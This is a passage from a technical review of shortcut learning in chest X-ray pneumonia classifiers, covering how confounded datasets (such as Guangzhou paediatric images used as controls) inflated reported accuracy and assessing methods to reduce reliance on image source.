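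Forty-seven of the 61 papers reported only internal tests, which could not have exposed the problem because the controls were still children. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these used a collection that already contained the training images. Even a separate collection would not expose the problem if it again used X-rays of sick adults and of healthy children from Guangzhou.

The reviewers also rated each paper with PROBAST, a checklist for the risk of bias in prediction models. For the selection of patients, they rated the risk as high in 45 papers, unclear in 10 and low in six. Of the 37 papers that used only deep learning, 26 did not report the age, sex or other characteristics of the patients in their training and test sets, so readers could not have spotted the mismatch without tracing the images themselves.

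### How children became the controls

Early in the pandemic, few hospitals had released COVID-19 X-rays, but radiologists were posting striking cases online to teach each other. Several people gathered these into downloadable collections. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, traced the datasets behind 201 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2021. They found that 68% used one such collection, which Joseph Paul Cohen's team maintained on GitHub.

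COVID-19 datasets contain few healthy people, so developers have to find them elsewhere. Sixty per cent of the papers used datasets from before the pandemic, some for pretraining but more often to supply patients without COVID-19. The Guangzhou dataset was the most popular of these, and according to the review it was commonly combined with data from adult COVID-19 patients outside China. In their later experimental paper, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call this the most common combination in peer-reviewed publications.

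About a third of the 201 papers used a remix, the review's term for a merger of existing datasets posted under a new name (Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets"). One of the two most common remixes, hosted on Kaggle, includes the Guangzhou children as controls. The other is COVIDx, in which Zhang and colleagues reported differences in sharpness and contrast. Anyone who downloaded the Kaggle remix also got the confounding, possibly without knowing that it included the Guangzhou dataset, so a count of papers that name that dataset probably misses such users.

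Datasets assembled from other datasets can also contain overlaps that are hard to notice. One team in the review trained a model on Cohen's collection and validated it on X-rays from Hannover, which Cohen's collection already contained. Another Kaggle dataset holds the same cases as Cohen's, and some researchers merged the two, which can put copies of one X-ray in both the training and the test set.

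The ages are missing because people who repost X-rays usually convert them from DICOM, the format hospitals use, to JPEG or PNG. This drops the DICOM header, which can record the patient's age and the machine. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) describes a Kaggle set of resized JPEG files, compressed to varying degrees and sorted into "covid" and "normal", with no other information. Resizing also hides the most obvious clue to age, the difference in size between a toddler's chest and an adult's. A radiologist would still tell them apart at once, but a developer who handles only folders of files may never look at the images.

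To find out how much of the available data came with usable documentation, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues ran two searches:

| Search | COVID-19 X-ray datasets found | Documented well enough to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Google's dataset search | 112 | 3 |
| References in papers and preprints | 64 | 9, including the same 3 |

Even among the nine datasets, only six gave the patients' ages, six described the X-ray machine and three mentioned any limitations. Researchers hardly used them. Only one appeared in more than two of the 201 papers, and it had the worst documentation of the nine. Their low use is partly due to timing, since none of them appeared in a paper before November 2020.

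Researchers can overlook patients' ages even when the files record them. In a review of the flaws of public datasets, Rafferty and Rajan write that the NIH collection contains only adults, but Rajaraman and colleagues counted 5,257 images of minors in it.

Medical imaging data in general still have these problems. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that 43% of competition tasks lacked information on the scanner, and 50% lacked the criteria for including patients. *Dataset Collections* (2026) compared public sets of 3D scans using perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar short codes, and found widespread reuse of the same images. Neither result is specific to chest X-rays.

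### Recent papers that stay in Guangzhou

Researchers still publish pneumonia classifiers trained and tested only on the Guangzhou images. The three papers below are examples of what such work reports, and they don't show how common it is. None of them adds images of adults, but none tests on children from anywhere else.

The best network in *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays*, a fine-tuned ResNet-50, classified 520 of 523 test images correctly (99.43%) and had an AUC of 0.9993. The paper lists the use of data from a single institution and the lack of external validation as limitations. It also describes the network as having strong potential as a screening tool, and presents its heatmaps as confirmation that the network relies on signs of disease and not on spurious cues.

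All 523 test images came from the Guangzhou training folder. The ResNet-50's balanced accuracy works out at 0.994, against 0.992 for Vangala and colleagues' program, which used only file properties. The network may well have learned to recognize pneumonia, but its score can't establish this, because file properties alone give almost the same accuracy on this folder. The official test folder, where the file differences disappear, would have been a harder and more informative test. The paper also describes a random split of images, with no step to keep each child's X-rays in the same set.

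Tanveer, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *XceptRf-Net*, combined a convolutional network called Xception with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. They report an accuracy of 98% and give the dataset's size as 5,863 images, the wrong total that circulates with the Kaggle copy. Their limitations section concedes that nobody has yet extensively studied how the model performs on other scanners, ages and clinical settings. (The abstract also says that the model classifies Fisher's iris dataset, a well-known table of flower measurements, which is evidently a slip.)

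Xception alone reached 90% on the test images, and adding features from the random forest brought every classifier above 96%. The paper describes creating the features first and then dividing them into training and test sets. This description does not rule out that the forest was trained on the labels of all the images. If it was, its features would have carried information about the test labels into the test, and the improvement would mean little.

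Hosseinabadi and Rohani (2026), in *Deep Learning Approach for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Pneumonia*, used 1,000 of the Guangzhou images to compare three networks. The best, RegNet, had a reported accuracy of 92.4% and sensitivity of 90.1%. The paper has no external test and no section on limitations, though it leaves larger and more diverse datasets to future work.

The paper's own counts of right and wrong answers contradict its headline figures. The network correctly classified 83 of 100 pneumonia cases and 54 of 65 normal images, so its accuracy and sensitivity were both 83%. These counts also total 165 images, but the stated test set was a fifth of 1,000, or 200.

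All three papers present their classifier as a promising aid for places with few radiologists. Nazim-E-Alam's test in Bangladesh comes closest to a trial of that idea. In that test, a classifier trained on X-rays from Guangzhou missed nearly all the sick children at its original threshold.

### Seven architectures on four adult collections

Rafferty and Rajan's experiments help show whether a newer architecture or a much larger collection would solve the problem. They trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four large, mainly adult collections and tested every network on all four. Each network learned from one source only, as in the Guangzhou papers. The table shows the AUC over six categories, including pneumonia and "no finding", averaged here over the seven architectures. Internal tests are in bold.

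| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The average AUC was 0.88 in the internal tests and 0.63 in the external ones. In 81 of the 84 external tests, the network did worse than it had on its own collection.

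No architecture was reliably better than the others. When trained on CheXpert, ResNet-101 reached 0.880 on PadChest, while the similar ResNeXt-101 reached 0.543. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed throughout, so differences like this may be due to chance.

They also set each network's thresholds on images from its own collection and used the same thresholds on the other collections. Networks trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR had sensitivities of 89% to 93% but specificities of only 21% to 32%. Like Xin and colleagues' network when tested on the NIH images of children, they produced far too many false positives.

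Earlier studies also found losses, but these are probably larger than a change of hospital alone would cause. Pooch and colleagues saw smaller drops for pneumonia between the same four collections, and more than half of the findings that Cohen and colleagues studied transferred well. An average AUC near 0.5 suggests that the networks did poorly even on enlarged hearts, which are easy to see. Some detail of how Rafferty and Rajan prepared the images or trained the networks may have made them unusually bad at transferring between hospitals.

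### What the counts leave open

The surveys of COVID-19 papers assess study designs, and a confounded design does not prove that a given network used the shortcut. Roberts and colleagues did not run any of the models. For 38 of the 61 papers, they could not judge the features behind the predictions, because a neural network learns its own features during training.

The share of 16 in 61 is also not a rate for the whole literature, because the reviewers had already excluded 258 papers that lacked essential details, such as how the team chose its final model. Some of these came from leading journals, and the reviewers do not report how many used the Guangzhou children's X-rays. The excluded papers may contain the fault more often if poor documentation tends to accompany careless use of data, but nobody has checked.

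Both surveys also cover studies done in a rush on a new disease, for which researchers had to get their sick and healthy patients from different places. Researchers building ordinary pneumonia classifiers rarely have to do this, because the Guangzhou dataset and the large adult collections include both groups. The surveys therefore provide little evidence of how often total confounding occurs in research on ordinary pneumonia.

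Published models are not the same as the software hospitals use. Only 13 of the 61 teams released their code, and only seven of those released the trained network, so a hospital could not have run most of these models. Most papers also did not state the threshold used to calculate their sensitivity and specificity, an omission that Roberts and colleagues say would get an application to the US Food and Drug Administration rejected. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm from AI systems, lists *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* as an incident report, although the review describes flawed papers and no misdiagnosed patients.

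## Attempts to remove or reduce the reliance on source

Researchers have tried to keep classifiers from relying on an image's source by changing the training images, the training procedure or the output scores. If a classifier does better at another hospital after its developers remove a suspected cue, the cue probably mattered. If its performance does not change, the cue may have been harmless or the developers may have failed to remove it.

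### Balancing the diagnoses within each source

The most direct remedy is to make sick patients equally common in every source. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, measured how much this can help. They combined 5,000 pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR with 5,000 healthy images from the NIH, then added a smaller number of pneumonia images from the NIH and healthy images from MIMIC-CXR. They saved all the images as JPEGs so that the file format could not become another cue. The external test used 400 pneumonia and 400 healthy images from PadChest.

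| Exceptions of each kind | Ordinary training: external AUC | Training with guessed sources | Training with known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.716 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| 250 | 0.686 | 0.827 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.789 | 0.899 |

The method in the last column sorts the training images into four groups by source and diagnosis, then gives priority to the group the network does worst on. Both methods used the same images and pretrained network, so the rise from 0.608 to 0.899 must come from how training handled the source. After ordinary training with 50 exceptions, the network ranked sick Boston patients above healthy NIH patients with an AUC of 0.99. For sick NIH patients and healthy Boston patients, the AUC was 0.05, so the network almost always ranked the healthy patient higher.

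Many collections don't record sources, so the team also tried to guess them. They trained a network with a loss that gives more weight to easy images, most of which follow the pattern. They then split the images into two groups by the network's scores and treated the groups as sources. This worked almost as well as knowing the sources when there were 500 exceptions, but clearly less well when there were 50.

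The same approach helped much less when the cue was the patient's sex. In two training sets for collapsed lung, a link between sex and diagnosis held in about 89% of the images, yet prioritizing the worst group raised the balanced AUC only from 0.833 to 0.849 in one and from 0.828 to 0.845 in the other. These networks evidently relied far less on sex than on the hospital.

Two design choices make the repair look better than it otherwise would. The team kept the pretrained DenseNet-121 fixed and trained only three new layers on top, so the results may not hold for a network trained end to end. They also chose the best version of each network using a validation set with 200 images from each of the four groups. That set had four times as many exceptions as the smallest training set.

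The team's own correction builds Bayes' rule into training. For each image, it calculates

predicted odds = [π / (1 − π)] × e^(η₁ − η₀)

where π is the share of the source's images that show pneumonia, and η₁ and η₀ are the network's raw scores for pneumonia and for healthy. The first factor already supplies the odds at the source, so the network has no reason to learn them. After training, the developer drops that factor.

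This method fails when a source lacks one of the diagnoses. If every image from Guangzhou shows pneumonia, π is 1 and the predicted odds are infinite whatever the network's scores are. The loss on those images is then zero, so the network learns nothing from them. Weighting images by the usual p(y)/p(y|s) does not help when source and diagnosis are totally confounded. In that case p(y|s) is 1 for every image, so the weights depend only on diagnosis, and source still coincides with diagnosis.

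Developers in that position need new images, such as those of healthy children and of adults with pneumonia that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues included in their balanced mixture. The last row of the table above suggests that even 50 images of each missing kind could help a lot, provided that the training method is given each image's source.

### Cropping, masking and normalising the images

Developers often try to remove signs of the source from the images. *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning* (2020) proposes this for cases where each diagnosis comes from its own dataset. Its preprocessing adjusts for the varying ranges of grey values that differently calibrated machines produce, then uses a network to find the lungs and removes everything else, including text and medical devices. It also blurs the edges of the lung mask by three pixels to avoid a sharp border. *Debiasing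 pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022), a study of lung nodules, claims that removing the pixels outside the lungs effectively removes training bias.

Removing everything outside the lungs, heart and large vessels does not remove all cues to the source. Dack and Dai's networks could identify the source collection almost perfectly from these structures alone, even with normalised grey values. Heatmaps for these images highlighted the lungs and heart.

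*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports a better result, with masking lowering the F1 score for identifying the source from 0.93 to 0.78. However, the score for the RSNA images was still 0.91 after masking. Maleki and colleagues took their images of healthy adults from the RSNA dataset, so their network could probably have identified the source even with masking. Masking also leaves the size and shape of the lungs visible, and these differ greatly between a three-year-old and an adult.

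Methods that target only the image background can't remove every source cue. In the dataset described in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), all 4,644 COVID-19 training and validation images come from one hospital in Brescia, Italy, while the healthy and pneumonia images come from Stanford. A network that ignored the background completely could still separate COVID-19 from the other two classes by the texture of the lungs in the Italian images.

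A lower score for recognising the source also doesn't guarantee a better pneumonia classifier. In the closest test among children, Nazim-E-Alam's, adding a second view that emphasised the lungs barely raised the AUC in Bangladesh. Putting all images into one format, size and compression is still worthwhile because it takes little work and removes differences unrelated to the patients.

### A second network that guesses the projection

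A nuisance variable, such as the projection, affects the image but is not a sign of the disease. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, tried to train a classifier whose score would contain no information about such a variable. They used CheXpert, the Stanford collection, in which 3.9% of PA images and 2.1% of AP images had a pneumonia label. At most hospitals, pneumonia is more common in AP images, since these often come from patients too ill to stand.

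They first trained a DenseNet-121 on 13 findings in the usual way, then trained a small second network, the adversary, to predict the projection from the pneumonia score alone. They then alternated between training the adversary on the whole dataset, with the classifier fixed, and adjusting the classifier once to lower its own loss while raising the adversary's. They repeated this until the adversary did no better than chance.

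They compared this with three simpler methods, running each three times. One weighted the images, and another matched the pneumonia rates of the two projections by deleting 77,117 AP images, about 40% of the frontal images. The third gave the network the projection as an extra input during training and replaced that input with its average value in the external test. That test used images from MIMIC-CXR, which were labeled by the same software as Stanford's.

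| Method | AUC at Stanford | AUC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Projection as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Matching by deletion | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary raised the external AUC by 0.036, about twice the spread between runs of the standard network, and nearly closed the gap between the two hospitals. This is fairly good evidence that the projection cue had hurt the classifier in Boston, but it is indirect, because the Boston images had no projection labels to show whether the link with pneumonia differed there. Matching also closed the gap, but by making the classifier worse at both hospitals. It deleted two fifths of the images, which evidently hurt the classifier more than the weak link between projection and pneumonia had.

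The 0.044 drop in AUC at Stanford is larger than the loss of the projection cue can explain. At the pneumonia rates given, projection alone has an AUC of only about 0.55, and adding it to a classifier with an AUC of 0.747 should raise that AUC by less than 0.01. The adversary may therefore have removed some real signs of pneumonia too, though the Stanford test had only 100 pneumonia images, so chance may explain part of the drop.

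The method inherently loses some performance. Because pneumonia was more common in PA images, even a perfect detector's scores would weakly predict the projection, and training penalises this. Under total confounding, for example if all the sick patients come from Guangzhou and all the healthy ones from the NIH, a perfect pneumonia score always reveals the source. The classifier can then prevent the adversary from identifying the source only by scoring sick and healthy patients alike.

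Janizek and colleagues repeated the procedure with age as the nuisance variable. The AUC in Boston was 0.695, no better than with standard training. They had expected this because they saw no reason for the link between age and pneumonia to differ between the two hospitals. The result is weak evidence that age was harmless, as the training made the scores of different age groups clearly more alike in only three of six comparisons.

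### Training only the last layer on the biased data

Jabbour and colleagues limited how much of the network could learn from biased data, in which a characteristic always matched the diagnosis of heart failure. They trained a DenseNet-121 on the Boston and Stanford collections, and then on pneumonia in their own patients with respiratory failure, where pneumonia was not linked to that characteristic. They then froze everything except the last layer, which combines 1,024 features into a score, and trained that layer to detect heart failure on the biased data. They reasoned that features useful for pneumonia, such as signs of fluid, would also help with heart failure.

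The table gives the AUC for heart failure in 111 test patients in whom the characteristic was unrelated to the diagnosis. The middle columns show how much of the gain came from the large collections alone.

| Characteristic linked to heart failure | Ordinary training | Large collections first, then all layers | Large collections first, then last layer | Full two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
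| Older | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Female | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Black | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

(For sex, the paper's text gives 0.66 for a network trained on the biased data, and its table of methods gives 0.59.)

For race and pacemakers, most of the gain came from starting with a network already trained on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays. Freezing the layers mattered more for age and body mass. The two-step score still predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92 after ordinary training, so the method weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. The test is also small, and the 95% intervals for age overlap (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92).

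In the experiments with artificial blur, the method matched unbiased training (0.82) when the blur was hard to detect, but reached only 0.69 when it was easy to detect. The method also works well only if the blur is not too strongly linked to pneumonia in the first step. Weak links reduced performance only slightly, but when the link was nearly total, the method did almost as badly as ordinary training on blur that was moderately easy or easy to detect.

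Unlike balancing, this method can work when a characteristic and a diagnosis coincide completely, because the first step adds information that the biased data lack. A developer with X-rays of sick children from Guangzhou and healthy adults from the NIH would need a related task for which both sources had sick and healthy patients. The source would also have to be hard to predict from the frozen features, which seems unlikely because networks recognise it so easily.

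### Marking the disease instead of labelling the image

A network trained on yes-or-no labels can use any part of the image to predict them. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether showing the network where the disease is would prevent this. Radiologists labelled 34,501 X-rays from one institution for nine findings and drew a box around each abnormality. The study trained CheXNet, a DenseNet-121, on the labels alone and CheXDet, an object detector, on the boxes. CheXDet proposes suspicious regions, scores each one, and uses the highest score for the whole image.

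With at least 40% of the training images, the two networks did about equally well on internal tests, but their external results differed more. The table covers the six findings the team tested for both classification on PadChest and localisation on NIH images. The localisation score rewards marks that overlap the radiologist's box by more than half and penalises marks elsewhere.

| Finding | PadChest AUC: CheXNet | PadChest AUC: CheXDet | Localisation: CheXNet | Localisation: CheXDet |
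|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The gain of 0.04 for pneumonia is statistically clear but modest. Adding more images with ordinary labels did not produce this gain. When the team added 179,919 such images from Stanford to CheXNet's training data, the model's AUC for pneumonia on PadChest fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

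Luo and colleagues conclude that the boxes taught CheXDet the correct signs and that this made it more reliable on external data. The table gives better evidence that CheXDet was more reliable than that it learned the correct signs. Localisation improved most for enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, where the external AUC hardly changed, while nodules had the largest gain in AUC and no gain in localisation. The localisation comparison is also uneven, because CheXDet was trained to draw boxes, whereas CheXNet's boxes came from thresholded heatmaps. CheXDet also had a different architecture and larger images (768 pixels a side, against 512), which may account for part of the gain on small findings.

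Boxes drawn around the pneumonia may help with total confounding, though this study did not test that. In an X-ray of a sick child, the area outside the box serves as an example of "no pneumonia" from the same machine and the same child. Grain and contrast are alike inside and outside the box, so a model cannot use them to tell the two areas apart. The Guangzhou images are sorted only by diagnosis, so someone would first have to draw the boxes. The team considers this extra work a drawback. It also believes that CheXDet still learned some shortcuts, because its performance also fell on external images.

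### Giving each group the same disease rate

*Prevalence calibration* corrects a classifier's scores without changing the network. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026), Kina and Petersen start from the observation that an ordinary classifier learns a different disease rate for each group of images. They tested collapsed lungs and chest drains, but not pneumonia.

Suppose 75% of the training patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without one. The method converts each score to odds and divides by the odds in the patient's group, which are 3 with a drain and 1/3 without. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.50, and a score of 0.40 for a patient without one becomes 0.67, so the second patient now ranks higher. In practice, the team fits a separate correction for each group on validation images, weighted so that sick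 and healthy patients count equally.

They trained a DenseNet-121 on 2,307 Stanford images with about the same link between drains and diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.23 when the test compared sick patients without drains to healthy patients with them, and recalibration raised this to 0.73. For patients who followed the pattern (sick with drains, healthy without), the AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.73. On a second dataset, the first AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the second fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The network had evidently learned real signs of a collapsed lung even though its score depended mostly on the drain, much as the totally confounded networks of Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues could still rank children.

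The test sets had only 100 images each. A second classifier supplied the drain labels for most Stanford images, and the team kept only the high-confidence labels. Staff or software would also have to determine whether each new patient has a drain.

The correction shifts all the scores within a group in the same direction, so it changes the ranking only between groups. It would therefore not change the AUC at a hospital where all the images come from one source. The correction cannot be fitted when source and diagnosis are completely confounded, because the odds of disease are infinite in a group with no healthy patients.

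### Checks before release

The simplest check is to tabulate diagnoses by source and age and have a radiologist read the table, which requires no neural network. This would have exposed the confounding in the COVID-19 papers that used the Guangzhou children as controls. Maleki and colleagues warn developers who pool images from several sites that the mix of diagnoses can differ between them. They also recommend involving medical experts, who would be unlikely to accept a comparison of sick children with healthy adults. Their other advice, to split the data before oversampling, augmentation or feature selection and to keep each patient's images together, prevents data leakage, which is a separate problem from reliance on source. Oversampling before the split had inflated one of their F1 scores by 71.2%.

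Such a table misses unrecorded differences, so developers should also train a network to predict the source. *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias* (2019) explains that the network could only guess if the sources did not differ. Ideally, developers use only images from healthy patients, so that the network cannot identify the source from signs of disease. The networks of Dack and Dai and of Rafferty and Rajan almost always identified the source, so a high score is normal for pooled collections. It becomes a warning when the diagnoses are also unevenly distributed across the sources. Developers can use the same method within a single hospital to look for differences between machines, periods or file types.

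To find out whether a finished classifier uses such a cue, developers can try to predict the cue from the classifier's score. Janizek and colleagues found that a network could predict a patient's sex from the X-ray with an AUC of 0.9997, but not from the pneumonia score. They then built four Stanford training sets of 20,000 images with increasingly unequal pneumonia rates in PA and AP images. The third column below is a calculation of how well a perfect pneumonia detector's answers would predict the projection.

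| Pneumonia rate, PA to AP | AUC for reading projection from the score | Same for a perfect detector | Pneumonia AUC in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.496 | 0.50 | 0.651 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.756 | 0.52 | 0.624 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.918 | 0.54 | 0.585 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.944 | 0.55 | 0.575 |

The classifier did worse in Boston the more information its score contained about the projection. The measured values are also far higher than real differences in disease could produce.

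*Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) proposes retraining the model on spurious labels as another check for biomedical data whose samples may not be independent. If the retrained model scores as well as the original, the original's high accuracy is not evidence that it learned to recognize the disease.

The next check is to test the model on sick and healthy patients from the same source. Maleki and colleagues found their network's failure by testing it only on healthy children from Guangzhou, but developers should include sick patients as well so that they can calculate an AUC.

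Reporting scores for each age group would expose a classifier that treats childhood as a sign of disease, a failure that an average can hide. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier for collapsed lungs that had an overall AUC of 0.81 on Stanford images. The AUC was 0.85 when all the sick patients had chest drains and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider on NIH images, where the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. The researchers recommend reporting results by sex, age and ethnicity, which requires datasets that record them.

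Finally, developers should fix the threshold on their own images before they run the external test. Choosing it on the test images would have hidden most of the failure in Bangladesh. If a hospital recalibrates the classifier on local images, it should measure sensitivity and specificity again on patients it did not use for the recalibration. Maleki and colleagues advise monitoring a classifier in use, because a new machine or protocol can change the images after the classifier has passed its tests.
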